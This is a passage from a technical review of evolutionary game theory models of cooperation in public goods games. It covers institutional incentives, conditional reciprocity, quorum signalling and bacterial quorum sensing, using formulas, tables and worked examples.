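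A lone protector among defectors therefore earns 0.93 less than they do, however effective protection would be. Full defection stays stable at every value of ω. Li and colleagues found that two saddle-node bifurcations change the other equilibria as ω rises:

| Effectiveness ω | New equilibria | Stable states |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.288 | none | full defection, full cooperation |
| above 0.288 | two unstable mixtures of all three strategies | full defection, full cooperation |
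| above 0.525 | two mixtures of protectors and defectors, one of them stable | full defection, full cooperation, protectors with defectors |

The stable mixture has 27 per cent protectors when it first appears, 45 per cent at ω = 0.7 and 50 per cent at ω = 0.9. With a larger quorum, protection must be more effective for the mixture to be stable. The mixture becomes stable at ω = 0.66 if a group needs three protectors and at ω = 0.83 if it needs four. In these two cases the mixture also exists at lower values of ω, but cooperators can invade it there.

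Protection makes it much easier for a population to move away from near-full defection. At ω = 0.9, the payoff equations imply that protectors can spread among defectors once they exceed about 8 per cent of the population, whereas ordinary cooperators need 54 per cent. But the population then stops at the mixture, where the average payoff is −0.58, compared with −4 under full defection and 1.3 under full cooperation.

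Protection can prevent full cooperation. If 55 per cent of players are ordinary cooperators and the rest are defectors, everyone ends up cooperating. If protectors replace those cooperators, the population settles at half protectors and half defectors, because protection also shields defectors from the losses they cause. These results assume an infinite population. In a finite one, chance could carry protectors past 8 per cent or eliminate them.

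### A bonus that grows while a group does well

An institution can also adjust the size of its incentive over time. In *Dynamic incentives and environmental feedback in public goods games*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) placed players on a square lattice. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of its four neighbours. Every group has its own bonus, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The bonus grows by a small step when the number of cooperators in the group exceeds a threshold and shrinks when the number falls below it. All five members receive the same bonus, whether or not they contribute.

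Without the bonus, cooperation on this lattice required a multiplication factor of about 3.75. The bonus lowered this requirement, and more so as the threshold rose from one cooperator to four. At a threshold of four, the level of cooperation was the same at factors from 2.5 to 3.75. At a threshold of five, the bonus was always zero because a group of five cannot contain more than five cooperators.

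An equal bonus does not change the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors within a group. It helps cooperators because neighbours on the lattice belong to partly different groups, and players compare their total earnings. This also suggests why a high threshold works better. With a threshold of one, a group of two cooperators and three defectors builds up a bonus that its defectors share, whereas with a threshold of four, only groups made up entirely of cooperators build one up. A bonus set by a single count for the whole population would give cooperators no advantage, because everybody would receive the same amount.

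Even with the bonus, cooperation at a factor of 3.2 fell from one half to almost zero within about ten rounds under every threshold. It then recovered under the higher thresholds, but under a threshold of one it reappeared only briefly. Hu and colleagues do not charge anyone for the bonus, so their results show how it affects cooperation but not whether it would be worth its cost.

### Paying cooperators when they are scarce

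Other researchers count the cost by having an outside funder pay for the rewards. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, review a formula for a funder who adds an amount θ to every cooperator's payoff. If random switches of strategy are rare, a well-mixed population spends this share of its time in full cooperation:

1/(1 + exp(−s(N − 1)(θ − D))),

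where s is the selection strength and D is the defector's advantage without the payment. The formula covers the plain public goods game. In the earlier example of 100 players in groups of five with a factor of 3, D is 0.42, and at a selection strength of 0.1 the population cooperates 1.5 per cent of the time. A payment of 0.42 raises that to 50 per cent, and a payment of 0.65 raises it to 90 per cent.

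This funder pays all cooperators all the time. A funder can save money by paying only when cooperators are scarce, and can measure scarcity in two ways. Under a population-based rule, the funder pays every cooperator while the number of cooperators in the population is at or below a threshold. Under a neighbourhood-based rule, the funder pays a cooperator if the number of cooperators among its neighbours is at or below a threshold.

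Nguyen and colleagues compared these rules in simulations of a pairwise prisoner's dilemma and left public goods games to future work. The 10,000 players occupied a square lattice, and each played with four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. After each round, players copied their highest-earning neighbour.

The population-based rule produced full cooperation only if the funder kept paying until almost everyone cooperated. The neighbourhood-based rule could produce full cooperation at lower cost when the funder paid only cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour. The neighbourhood-based rule had also performed better in earlier simulations by Han and colleagues.

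Nguyen and colleagues define total welfare as everything the players receive, including the payments, minus what the funder spends. Among payments that led more than 90 per cent of players to cooperate under this local rule, about 2.6 per cooperator minimised total spending and about 3.0 maximised welfare. In their standard case, cooperators receive everything the funder spends, so the payments cancel out. Welfare then depends only on what players earn from the game, and spending more than the minimum does not in itself reduce it.

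If part of each payment is lost before it reaches the recipient, spending reduces welfare directly. If each unit spent is worth more than one unit to the recipient, welfare in the well-mixed model rises without limit as payments grow, so maximising it would mean spending as much as possible. The welfare total in that model also covers only the time while cooperators and defectors are both present, so it leaves out what players earn once everyone cooperates, which is probably the main benefit of a successful programme.

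### When spending more produces less cooperation

*Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) reports that a larger payment to each cooperator never reduces cooperation in a well-mixed population or on a square lattice, but can reduce it on a scale-free network, where a few players have very many partners and most have few. This study and its follow-up, *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023), again use the pairwise prisoner's dilemma.

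The researchers compared networks with low clustering, where a player's partners are rarely partners of each other, and high clustering, where they often are. When players always copied their best-earning partner, networks with low clustering reached a high level of cooperation without any payments. Medium payments to a wide range of cooperators could push cooperation below that level. These payments were large enough to keep the recipients cooperating but too small to help them convert the defectors around them. Defectors kept exploiting these cooperators and could spread from there into groups of cooperators. Cooperation then rose and fell in cycles while the funder kept paying.

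In highly clustered networks, by contrast, a small payment at almost any point in the decline of cooperation reversed it. Under the population-based rule, paying while more than half the population cooperated raised the cost with little benefit. The 2023 study also let players copy a random partner with a probability that depended on the difference in earnings. Payments could then backfire in highly clustered networks too, although successful programmes there still cost at most a tenth as much as in networks with low clustering.

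Under this random copying, the neighbourhood-based rule achieved the largest gains in cooperation at the lowest cost when the funder chose payments and thresholds well, but it was also the rule most likely to reduce cooperation when the funder chose them badly. When players always copied the best earner, the funder could avoid this risk by combining local information with a player's number of partners and leaving out the least connected 5 per cent of players. This also cost less than using either kind of information alone.

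None of these comparisons includes the cost of gathering the information. A population-based rule requires one overall figure, which a sample might supply. A neighbourhood-based rule requires information on what each cooperator's neighbours are doing in every round. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that the number of partners is nearly free to observe on a social network. Sun and colleagues note that local institutions need extra information and that their model leaves out its cost.

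The cost of checking each cooperator's neighbourhood could reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose a global rule pays 2.6 to every cooperator, and a local rule pays the same amount to only one cooperator in five. The local rule saves 2.08 per cooperator each round, so it is cheaper only if each check costs less than that.

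## Players who contribute only if enough of their group did so last time

Players who can see how many others contribute do not need an institution to count for them. If the same group meets more than once, this information feedback lets them stop contributing when too few others take part.

Repetition helps cooperation only if some players react to what they saw in earlier rounds. Otherwise, defectors in every round save the net cost of contributing.

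### The strictest rule

*The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, 1988) analyses such players, and *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) restates the game in a general form. Groups of n players form at random from a large population. After each round, another follows with probability w, so a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and keep contributing only if enough of the others contributed in the previous round. Defectors never contribute. Strategies that earn more over the whole game spread, and then new groups form.

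Under the strictest rule, all n − 1 others must have contributed, so a single defector ends contributions in its group after one round. Let p be the share of reciprocators in the population. In the first round, contributing costs a reciprocator (1 − r/n)c, net of what it gets back. Later rounds are worth something only if all the co-players reciprocate too, which happens with probability p^(n−1). A reciprocator then earns (r − 1)c in each of the w/(1 − w) further rounds it can expect, whereas a defector in the same seat would earn nothing after the first. Per unit of cost, the reciprocator's advantage is

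p^(n−1)(r − 1)w/(1 − w) − (1 − r/n),

which is zero at the tipping share

p* = [(1 − r/n)(1 − w)/((r − 1)w)]^(1/(n−1)).

The table uses a multiplication factor of 3. Its second column gives the value of p^(n−1) at the tipping share in the ten-round game.

| Group size | Chance of only reciprocating co-players at p* | p*, 10 rounds (w = 0.9) | p*, 100 rounds (w = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
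| 10 | 3.9% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 4.7% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5.2% | 0.94 | 0.90 |

groups of 5: all defect ● ←——— ○ ———→ ———→ ● all reciprocate

groups of 20: all defect ● ←——— ←——— ←——— ○ —→ ● all reciprocate

Without information feedback, defection would take over in every row. With it, full contribution is stable at every group size, but its basin of attraction shrinks quickly as groups grow. Reciprocators can spread even if only one in twenty of them, or fewer, lands in a group with no defector. To do so, they must make up 39 per cent of the population in groups of five and 85 per cent in groups of 20, where all 19 co-players have to be reciprocators. Making games ten times as long lowers the threshold for groups of 20 only to 75 per cent. The falling return per player is not the main cause of the higher threshold in larger groups. If r rises with group size so that r/n stays at 0.6,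 the threshold in groups of 20 is still 75 per cent.

### Laxer rules and coexistence with defectors

Reciprocators can also settle for less. Suppose they continue if at least M members of the group contributed, themselves included, so that M = n is the strictest rule. A reciprocator's contribution now makes a difference to later rounds only if exactly M − 1 of its co-players reciprocate. It then keeps the group going and earns (rM/n − 1)c per round where a defector would earn nothing. If M or more co-players reciprocate, the group continues anyway, and a defector saves (1 − r/n)c in every round. The advantage of reciprocating becomes

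[w/(1 − w)] × [P(M − 1)(rM/n − 1) − P(M or more)(1 − r/n)] − (1 − r/n),

where P is the probability of having that many reciprocating co-players. For groups of five with r = 3 and w = 0.9, it gives these outcomes:

| Contributors required (M) | Tipping share | Stable outcome above it | Groups that keep contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | reciprocators only | 100% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 92% reciprocators | 95% |
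| 3 | 0.11 | 63% reciprocators | 74% |
| 2 | none | full defection | none |

A tolerant rule is easier to establish because a few reciprocators are more likely to be grouped with two other reciprocators than with four. But, as in the earlier threshold games, defectors do better once most groups have more contributors than they need, so the result is a stable mixture of reciprocators and defectors. At M = 2, contributors earn too little to make up for their first-round losses, even in groups that continue to cooperate.

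Tolerance helps much less in large groups. In groups of 20 with the same r and w, requiring 19 contributors instead of 20 lowers the tipping share from 0.85 to 0.79, and requiring 15 or fewer makes full defection the only stable outcome.

Since every tipping share in these tables is above zero, a lone reciprocator always loses. Boyd and colleagues asked whether weak kinship could help reciprocity spread when it is rare. In their model, foraging bands form at random within larger ethnolinguistic groups whose members are slightly related, so a rare reciprocator is more likely to meet another. For bands of ten and a relatedness of 0.07, near the top of the range of estimates, a rare reciprocator has by their formulas a 15 per cent chance of being in a band with at least three reciprocators, but only a 0.02 per cent chance of being in one with at least eight. At a relatedness of 0.01, the lower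 estimate, the chance of being in a band with at least three falls to 0.6 per cent. Tolerant rules can therefore spread from rarity under plausible conditions, but strict ones hardly ever can. The tolerant rules then settle at a low share, and many bands don't cooperate at all. Boyd and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a poor explanation of widespread cooperation in sizable groups, and that conditional punishment is a better one, since a minority of punishers may be enough to make everyone contribute.

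In *Emergence Of Fairness In Repeated Group Interactions*, Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied which threshold evolves when players can differ in how much they demand, treating the threshold as a player's idea of a fair group outcome. They found both tipping points and coexistence, as in the table, and populations that cycled between cooperation and defection. The level of fairness that emerged depended on the dilemma, and for a given group size one threshold promoted cooperation best. That threshold can lie between the extremes, and the table suggests this is because a strict rule has trouble getting started and a lax one supports too many defectors.

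Group size also limits whether three strategies can coexist. According to *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012), unconditional cooperators, defectors and players who respond to both their own last move and those of others can coexist in groups of up to four. The range of starting mixes that leads to coexistence shrinks with each added player.

### What one mistake does

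Suppose now that each intended contribution fails one time in a hundred, through forgetfulness or bad luck. Under the strictest rule, the first failure ends cooperation for the rest of the game, even in a group of only reciprocators. On average, the first failure comes after about 20 rounds in a group of five and about five rounds in a group of 20. In a game with w = 0.9, the group of five then keeps contributing for an average of 6.9 rounds instead of the ten expected without errors, and the group of 20 for 3.8. The tipping shares rise to about 0.43 for groups of five and 0.91 for groups of 20.

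With a threshold below n, players keep contributing after some mistakes, but they respond the same way to deliberate defection. If a group of five tolerates one missing contribution, one member can defect in every round while the other four keep contributing.

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, allowed every rule that sets a first move and a response to each possible number of contributors in the last round, instead of choosing particular rules in advance. This gives 128 rules for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. Populations had 100 players, games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players made the wrong move 5 per cent of the time. The most successful rule was to contribute after a round in which everybody contributed or nobody did, and otherwise defect. No threshold can express this rule, which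 the researchers call all-or-none and which for two players is the same as win-stay, lose-shift.

If one member of an all-or-none group fails to contribute, everyone defects in the next round. Because that round is unanimous, everyone contributes in the one after, so the group loses a single round of cooperation. Players who follow this rule also exploit unconditional cooperators, which prevents those cooperators from spreading by drift and letting defectors invade.

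Recovery is not free, however. All members of such a group intend the same move every time, and they intend to contribute whenever the previous round was free of mistakes. With a 5 per cent error rate, that is 77 per cent of rounds in groups of five and 60 per cent in groups of ten. Among defectors the rule is expensive, because its followers try again every second round. In the game above, the tipping share against defectors works out as

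[(1 − r/n)/((r − 1)w)]^(1/(n−1)),

the same as for strict reciprocators but without the factor 1 − w. It is 0.69 in groups of five and 0.96 in groups of 20, compared with 0.39 and 0.85 when nobody makes mistakes. Pinheiro and colleagues also found a tipping point between all-or-none players and defectors. They conclude that the rule does well whatever the group size, but they held r/n at 0.85, so the multiplication factor rose from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten.

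The rule has relatives with longer memories. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, started from three properties: a strategy should go on cooperating after mutual cooperation, recover from errors within h rounds, and answer any defection with h rounds of defection. They proved that every strategy with these properties is equivalent to an all-or-none rule that looks back h rounds. In an endless game with rare errors, no other strategy can do better against a group of such players if, in the notation used here,

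h ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

One round of retaliation is enough to make all-or-none cooperation stable if r is at least 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.67 in groups of five and below 2 in groups of any size. When r is 1.2, groups of five need four rounds and groups of 20 need five. Group size therefore has little effect on whether all-or-none cooperation is stable, though it strongly affects whether a population that starts with other strategies can reach it.

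Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, require more of a strategy. It should aim at full cooperation despite errors but never let a co-player earn more than it does. Their solution needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds, or 39 rounds in a group of 20. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), any error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation when players follow fixed reactions to others' last moves. When players also consider their own last move, as in all-or-none, some of the advantage survives as long as errors are rare.

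### Watching the whole population

If players respond in proportion to what others contribute rather than at a threshold, a defector also has less influence in a larger group. Takezawa and Price (2010) revisited Boyd and Richerson's problem with players who vary the size of their contributions, and Takezawa reports that letting them follow the average contribution of the others changes the basin of attraction considerably. Whether the change favors reciprocators depends on group size. Suppose that r = 3 and w = 0.9, and that reciprocators first contribute in full and then match the average of their co-players. The payoffs give a tipping share of 0.33 in groups of five, slightly easier to reach than the strict rule's 0.39. In groups of 20 it is 0.98, because one defector lowers the average that each of the others sees by only a nineteenth, and contributions fade too slowly to hurt the defector.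 In groups of more than 21, even a population consisting only of these reciprocators cannot resist defectors.

In the limit, players respond to the share of contributors in a very large population. What follows is an inference from Boyd and Richerson's payoffs, not a published result. Groups play as before, but reciprocators now continue if the share of contributors in the whole population was at least some threshold, say one half. A single defector does not change that share. Its group carries on contributing, and it gains (1 − r/n)c in every round, or 4c over a ten-round game in groups of five with r = 3. Defectors therefore spread. Once the share of reciprocators falls below one half, they all stop after the first round, in every group at once. Even then they earn less than defectors, by 0.4c, because they still pay in the first round. The advantage of reciprocating is negative at every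 share:

all defect ● ←——— ←——— ←——— ○ all reciprocate

A population that starts with 99 per cent reciprocators takes about 1.1 time units to reach the threshold. Defectors then spread at a tenth of their earlier speed, but cooperation beyond the first round has already ended. Moving the threshold only changes the time at which it ends. Local information sustains cooperation because a defector loses income when its own group stops contributing. When the whole population stops, defectors and reciprocators lose the same later rounds, so stopping gives reciprocators no relative advantage.

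One apparent exception arises when the population is finite and the rule requires everyone to contribute, because a single defection then crosses the threshold. For example, with 100 players in groups of five, a lone defector earns 2.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas it could have expected 20 over the whole game by contributing. A player who compares these amounts will contribute. But in evolutionary models, players copy whoever earns more. The defector's group-mates earn 1.4 and everyone else earns 2, so the defector is still the most successful player and others copy it. The exception therefore applies to players who reason about their own earnings or learn from them, but not to players who imitate others.

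Even among players who reason, a rule that requires everyone to have contributed breaks down when players make mistakes. If intended contributions fail one time in a hundred, a group of 100 gets through a round without a failure only 37 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never does. A workable threshold for 1,000 players would have to allow for the ten or so failures expected each round, and probably about twenty to be safe, but a few players could then defect deliberately and have it pass for a mistake.

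Population-wide retaliation can also arise without any published figure. Duffy and Xie (2016) study a finite population whose members play in new, random and anonymous groups each period. If everyone who meets a defector stops contributing, defection spreads from group to group and eventually reaches the player who started it, and a single mistaken defection can spread in the same way.

### Other ways to use what players see

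Reciprocators stop contributing when contributions are low. Under the payoff formulas in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023), conditional players instead start contributing when their group has fallen short of its target, if the risk is at or above a level they tolerate. They begin as defectors and pay a fee to observe the early rounds. Groups of six need three contributors to be safe from a collective loss, and a game lasts five rounds on average.

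Hua and colleagues gave each player an endowment of 1 and set both the contribution and the observation fee at 0.1. When the risk was 0.5, above the tolerated level, and conditional players switched in the second round, they could coexist stably with cooperators and defectors. Most starting mixtures led to this outcome, but full defection was also stable, as was a mixture of defectors and conditional players. If conditional players waited until the fifth round to switch, they disappeared, leaving either full defection or a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

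Hua and colleagues' example does not support their further claim that conditional cooperation helps when the risk is low. Its risk of 0.25 is below the tolerated level, so the conditional players never contribute. They are defectors who pay an observation fee of 0.3, and there are no ordinary defectors to compete with them. In Liu and colleagues' game, which has the same group size, target and payoffs, contributing was never advantageous at a constant risk below 0.29, so without the fee the cooperators would die out in Hua and colleagues' example too.

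A more surprising rule comes from Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*. Experimenters have found that about a tenth of participants match the contributions of others up to roughly one half and contribute less when others give more. Otsubo and colleagues simulated these hump-shaped players alongside unconditional cooperators, defectors and players who match the average at every level. Each of 250 groups played until contributions settled, and evolution ran for 50,000 generations from a population of defectors. The benefit followed an S-shaped curve centred on an average contribution of one half. With a fairly steep curve, the simulations ended as follows:

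| Group size | Most common strategy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | players who match the average (96%) | high |
| 12 | hump-shaped players (56%), with 23% unconditional cooperators | 56% |
| 16 | defectors (49%) | 5% |

Without hump-shaped players, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more. Adding these partial free riders extended cooperation to groups of 13, because they can coexist with unconditional cooperators. A group of 12 hump-shaped players never gets past an average contribution of one half. If an unconditional cooperator replaces one of them, the other 11 settle at 48 per cent each and the group average rises to 52 per cent, just enough to produce the benefit. Because the cooperator's contribution is decisive, unconditional cooperation is advantageous when cooperators are rare. Otsubo and colleagues found that this depends on where the hump lies. If players start to cut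 back before the group reaches the level it needs, the strategy does badly and can undermine cooperation. Cooperation still fails in large enough groups, even though the model lets the benefit of full cooperation grow in proportion to group size.

All these players respond to a total or an average. Reputations carry more information, because they identify who defected. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds 128 social norms that keep cooperation stable in groups. Its condition for groups of three shows what the extra information is worth. Let b be the probability that a follower of the norm contributes when the whole group follows it, and a the probability when one member is an unconditional defector. Defectors cannot invade if

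r > 3b/(3b − 2a).

If followers ignore reputations, a equals b and r must exceed the group size of 3, as in the plain game. If they contribute 95 per cent of the time among themselves (a = 0.95) and 5 per cent alongside a defector (b = 0.05), an r of 1.04 is enough. Under the 128 norms, the required r approaches 1 as errors become rare.

*Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) studies a game in which contributions benefit only the other members of the group. Its reciprocators pass on help they have received and also help those who helped others. They coexist with defectors instead of replacing them, and their share of the population falls as groups grow, even though they use information about past generosity.

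## Signals that tell a group whether enough members are ready

Players who respond to past contributions have to contribute at least once before they learn whether enough others will. A signal sent in advance can spare them that contribution. But signalling may also reduce a player's payoff, and a player can signal and then not contribute.

### Signalling for a quorum

*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) models a group that only sometimes needs a joint effort. When it does, at least M of its n members must contribute. If j members contribute and j reaches this quorum, every member receives rjc/n, as in the usual public goods game. Otherwise they receive nothing. Contributors give up c either way, and contributions made when there is no need are wasted.

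Each player first sees whether there is a need, and then either sends a signal at a small cost or stays silent. Next, each decides whether to contribute according to whether most of the group signalled. A strategy specifies what to send in each situation and how to respond to each majority, which gives 16 strategies. The most important are these:

| Strategy | Signals | Contributes |
|---|---|---|
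| honest signaller | when there is a need | if most signalled |
| reverse signaller | when there is no need | if most were silent |
| silent responder | never | if most signalled |
| silent contributor | never | if most were silent |
| liar | when there is a need | never |
| defector | never | never |

The main example has groups of nine, a quorum of five, a multiplication factor of 10 and a contribution of 0.5. Because the factor exceeds the group size, a member's own contribution returns more to that member than they put in whenever the group reaches its quorum. The problem for each member is to avoid contributing when too few others do or when there is no need.

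Without signals, players can only contribute always or never. The payoffs then give these outcomes in a large population, with full defection also stable in every case:

| How often there is a need | Tipping share | Stable outcome above it |
|---|---|---|
| always | 33% | everyone contributes |
| 80% of the time | 36% | 82% contributors |
| half the time | none | full defection only |

Signals prevent the waste. The next table shows how honest signallers fare against one rival strategy at a time when sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1. The figures don't depend on how often the need arises, because players using these strategies signal or contribute only when it does.

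| Rival | Tipping share of honest signallers | Stable outcome above it |
|---|---|---|
| defector | 20% | 85% honest signallers |
| silent responder | 16% | 84% honest signallers |
| liar | 33% | honest signallers only |

An honest signaller among defectors loses 0.1 by signalling rather than the 0.5 it would lose by contributing, so honest signallers can start from a smaller share of the population. Liars are harder to displace because their signals lead honest players to contribute when the quorum is out of reach. Honest signallers and liars both lose 0.1 by signalling, so that loss doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs, and they compete as contributors and defectors do when there is always a need. Players can use signals to decide when to contribute, but they still have an incentive to free ride, and honest signallers can exclude liars here only because r exceeds n.

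Silent responders contribute when asked but leave the signalling to others. In the mixture with 84 per cent honest signallers, about 99 per cent of groups still have a majority of signallers and so reach the quorum when they need to. Doubling the cost of the signal to 0.2 lowers the honest share to 80 per cent and the success rate to 98 per cent.

Pacheco and colleagues calculated how much time a population of 100 spends in each of the 16 strategies when random switches of strategy are rare. This calculation leaves out mixtures of strategies. Honest signalling dominated over a wide range of conditions, provided that a signal cost less than half a contribution. When there was always a need, signals carried no information and players did not pay for them.

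In larger groups, the size of the quorum matters more. With 18 members and the same factor of 10, a contribution beyond the quorum returns only 56 per cent of its cost. Honest signallers and liars then have these stable outcomes:

| Quorum | Tipping share of honest signallers | Stable share above it | Groups that reach the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 42% | 59% | 85% |
| 14 | 64% | 90% | 97% |
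| 18 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* shows that a contribution is most likely to be decisive when a fraction (M − 1)/(n − 1) of the population contributes. A higher quorum therefore supports more honest signallers, but they need a larger share of the population before they can spread. In calculations by Pacheco and colleagues, signalling strategies also became more common as the quorum rose, and larger groups needed a stricter quorum for signalling to emerge.

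Honest signalling is less secure when the need is frequent. In one example, where there was a need 80 per cent of the time, reverse signallers could replace honest ones because signalling lowers a player's payoff and they signal only when there is no need. Silent contributors could then replace reverse signallers. The first few avoid the loss from signalling but can still use other players' signals to know when not to contribute. Once they take over, nobody signals and everyone contributes even when there is no need, which lets honest signallers return. Of these three strategies, only honest signalling could invade a population of defectors.

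Signalling is valuable in the model partly because players see for themselves whether there is a need but cannot act on what they see. If they could, players who contributed whenever they saw a need would coordinate just as well without losing payoff to signalling.

### Cues, signals and honesty in bacteria

Whether signalling can begin depends partly on whose payoff it reduces. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives a two-player example in which signalling and listening both reduce a player's payoff, and a population where nobody does either is stable. If only false signals reduce the sender's payoff, this silent state is no longer an equilibrium.

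Some bacteria come close to this arrangement. In quorum sensing, cells release a molecule and switch on certain genes when its concentration around them is high enough. In most known systems, the molecule is a dedicated signal, which cells make separately from the public good. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) instead models a cue that cells release as a by-product of cooperating. *Lactococcus lactis*, for example, makes nisin, a toxin that kills other bacteria. Its cells always release a little nisin, and they produce much more when they detect enough of it.

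In the model, a group of nine needs at least three producers. If it has them, every member's metabolic cost falls by a fraction b. The basic cost of living is 1, full production adds 0.3, and sensing adds 0.01 in the example below. Cells able to produce the good release the cue for free. Sensing producers switch to full production only if they detect at least three doses, counting their own. For random groups in a large population, the payoffs give these outcomes against defectors:

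| Benefit b | Producers | Tipping share | Stable share above it | Groups with enough producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | non-sensing | none | 0% | none |
| 0.5 | sensing | 4% | 35% | 66% |
| 0.6 | non-sensing | 25% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.6 | sensing | 3% | 42% | 80% |

Sensing makes it much easier for cooperation to start because rare producers no longer waste resources on production that achieves nothing. At a benefit of 0.5, the model by Czárán and colleagues allows cooperation in well-mixed populations only with sensing, which contradicts their conclusion that sensing does not noticeably help cooperation in such populations.

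The model also includes liars, which release the molecule at a fitness penalty but never switch to full production. Liars appeared only when the fitness penalties for signalling and sensing were small, and even then they were rare. Czárán and colleagues found substantially fewer cheats than earlier models of quorum sensing, such as the one in *Microbial Communication, Cooperation and Cheating* (Czárán and Hoekstra, 2009). They attribute this to the fact that releasing the molecule reduces the fitness of liars but not of producers.

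Liars also gain little because the model assumes that the number of doses that switches on production equals the number of producers the group needs. If a group has enough producers, they switch on without the liar. If it has too few, a false dose may switch them on, but the group still falls short and the liar gains nothing. Lying can pay only where neighbouring cells belong to different, overlapping groups, as on the lattice that Czárán and colleagues simulated. They leave separating the two thresholds to later work.

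A cue could become a dedicated signal if cells released extra amounts of it for the effect on other cells. The model includes producers that release this extra dose at some loss of fitness, but they never became more common than mutation alone would make them. Czárán and colleagues leave open how cue-based sensing evolved and why most systems nevertheless use a separate molecule. Most of the cue-based systems they know of control toxins, so some other constraint may limit where cues can work.

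A dedicated signal can stay fairly honest if the same gene controls both the signal and the contribution. *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats* (Allen, McNally and colleagues, 2016) describes such a link in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which secretes an enzyme that digests protein. Cells without a working receptor for the signal produce little signal and little enzyme, so they free ride without falsely signalling that they contribute. Mutants that signalled strongly but produced little enzyme could exploit the others, yet samples from patients commonly contain the low-signal type. Some other mutants resemble silent responders, in that they respond to the signal without making it, and *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* reports that they can cheat when they grow on adenosine.

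### How far the molecule spreads

The spread of the molecule determines whose cooperation a cell detects. Allen and colleagues show what difference this makes with a model in which n randomly chosen cells found each group. If cooperators always contribute fully, this is the plain public goods game, and they spread only if r exceeds n. Suppose instead that each cooperator's output, and its cost, is proportional to the share of cooperators in its own group. If x is their share in the whole population, the payoffs imply that cooperators spread when

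r > n(1 + (n − 1)x)/(1 + 2(n − 1)x).

With ten founders and a factor of 7, cooperators now spread once they make up more than about 8 per cent of the population:

all defect ● ←— ○ ———→ ———→ ———→ ● all cooperate

When the multiplication factor is below about 5.3, every mixed population still evolves to full defection. Local sensing helps cooperators because they contribute most in the groups where they receive most from each other.

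If the molecule spread through the whole population, cooperators would produce the same amount in every group. Their costs and the benefits to others would change in the same proportion, so the condition would again be r > n. In Czárán and colleagues' model, sensing also loses its value when groups are very large, because every group then has the same composition as the population. Sensing is most useful when the number of nearby producers varies and is often close to the number required.

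In a well-shaken flask, the molecule mixes quickly and each cell detects roughly the average concentration for the flask. If the population is divided among many separate flasks or droplets, this average is still local information. The concentration can be high either because many cells are releasing the molecule or because little of it is escaping. Czárán and colleagues cite some evidence that bacteria can tell these cases apart using two molecules that decay at different rates.

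### Sensing and non-sensing strains in competition

Bruger (2016), in *Quorum Sensing and the Stabilization of Cooperative Behavior in Vibrio Bacteria*, compared three strains of the marine bacterium *Vibrio harveyi*. Their only source of carbon was casein, a protein that an enzyme breaks down outside the cell. One strain adjusted its enzyme production in response to the signal, one always produced the enzyme, and the third, the defectors, produced very little. Grown alone, the defectors reached only about 4 per cent of the signal-sensing strain's density.

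Bruger mixed the strains at 99 to 1, let them grow for a day in shaken cultures, diluted them a thousandfold and repeated the cycle. Defectors that started at 1 per cent quickly took over from the constant producers, and the culture's density collapsed. Against sensing cells, defectors stayed close to 1 per cent. But sensing cells that started at 1 per cent did not spread among defectors either. At low density the sensing cells made little enzyme, so they avoided the constant producers' disadvantage and grew as fast as defectors, but no faster.

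This result may not be due to the enzyme alone, because the gene missing in the defectors controls about a tenth of the genome. *Quorum sensing in Vibrio controls carbon metabolism to optimize growth* reports that, in a related strain, cells locked in the low-density state outgrew normal cells on fresh glucose but lost to them as nutrients ran out. Quorum sensing therefore affects growth even when cells do not depend on the shared enzyme for food.

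Bruger also added signal molecules to the cultures, so that sensing cells behaved as if they were always at high density. Defectors and mutants with reduced luminescence, another trait controlled by quorum sensing, began to spread after about 20 generations. By the 70th generation they made up nearly 90 per cent of the population. Most of them had evolved from the sensing strain, not from the defectors Bruger had added. The sensing strain still lasted longer than the constant producers.

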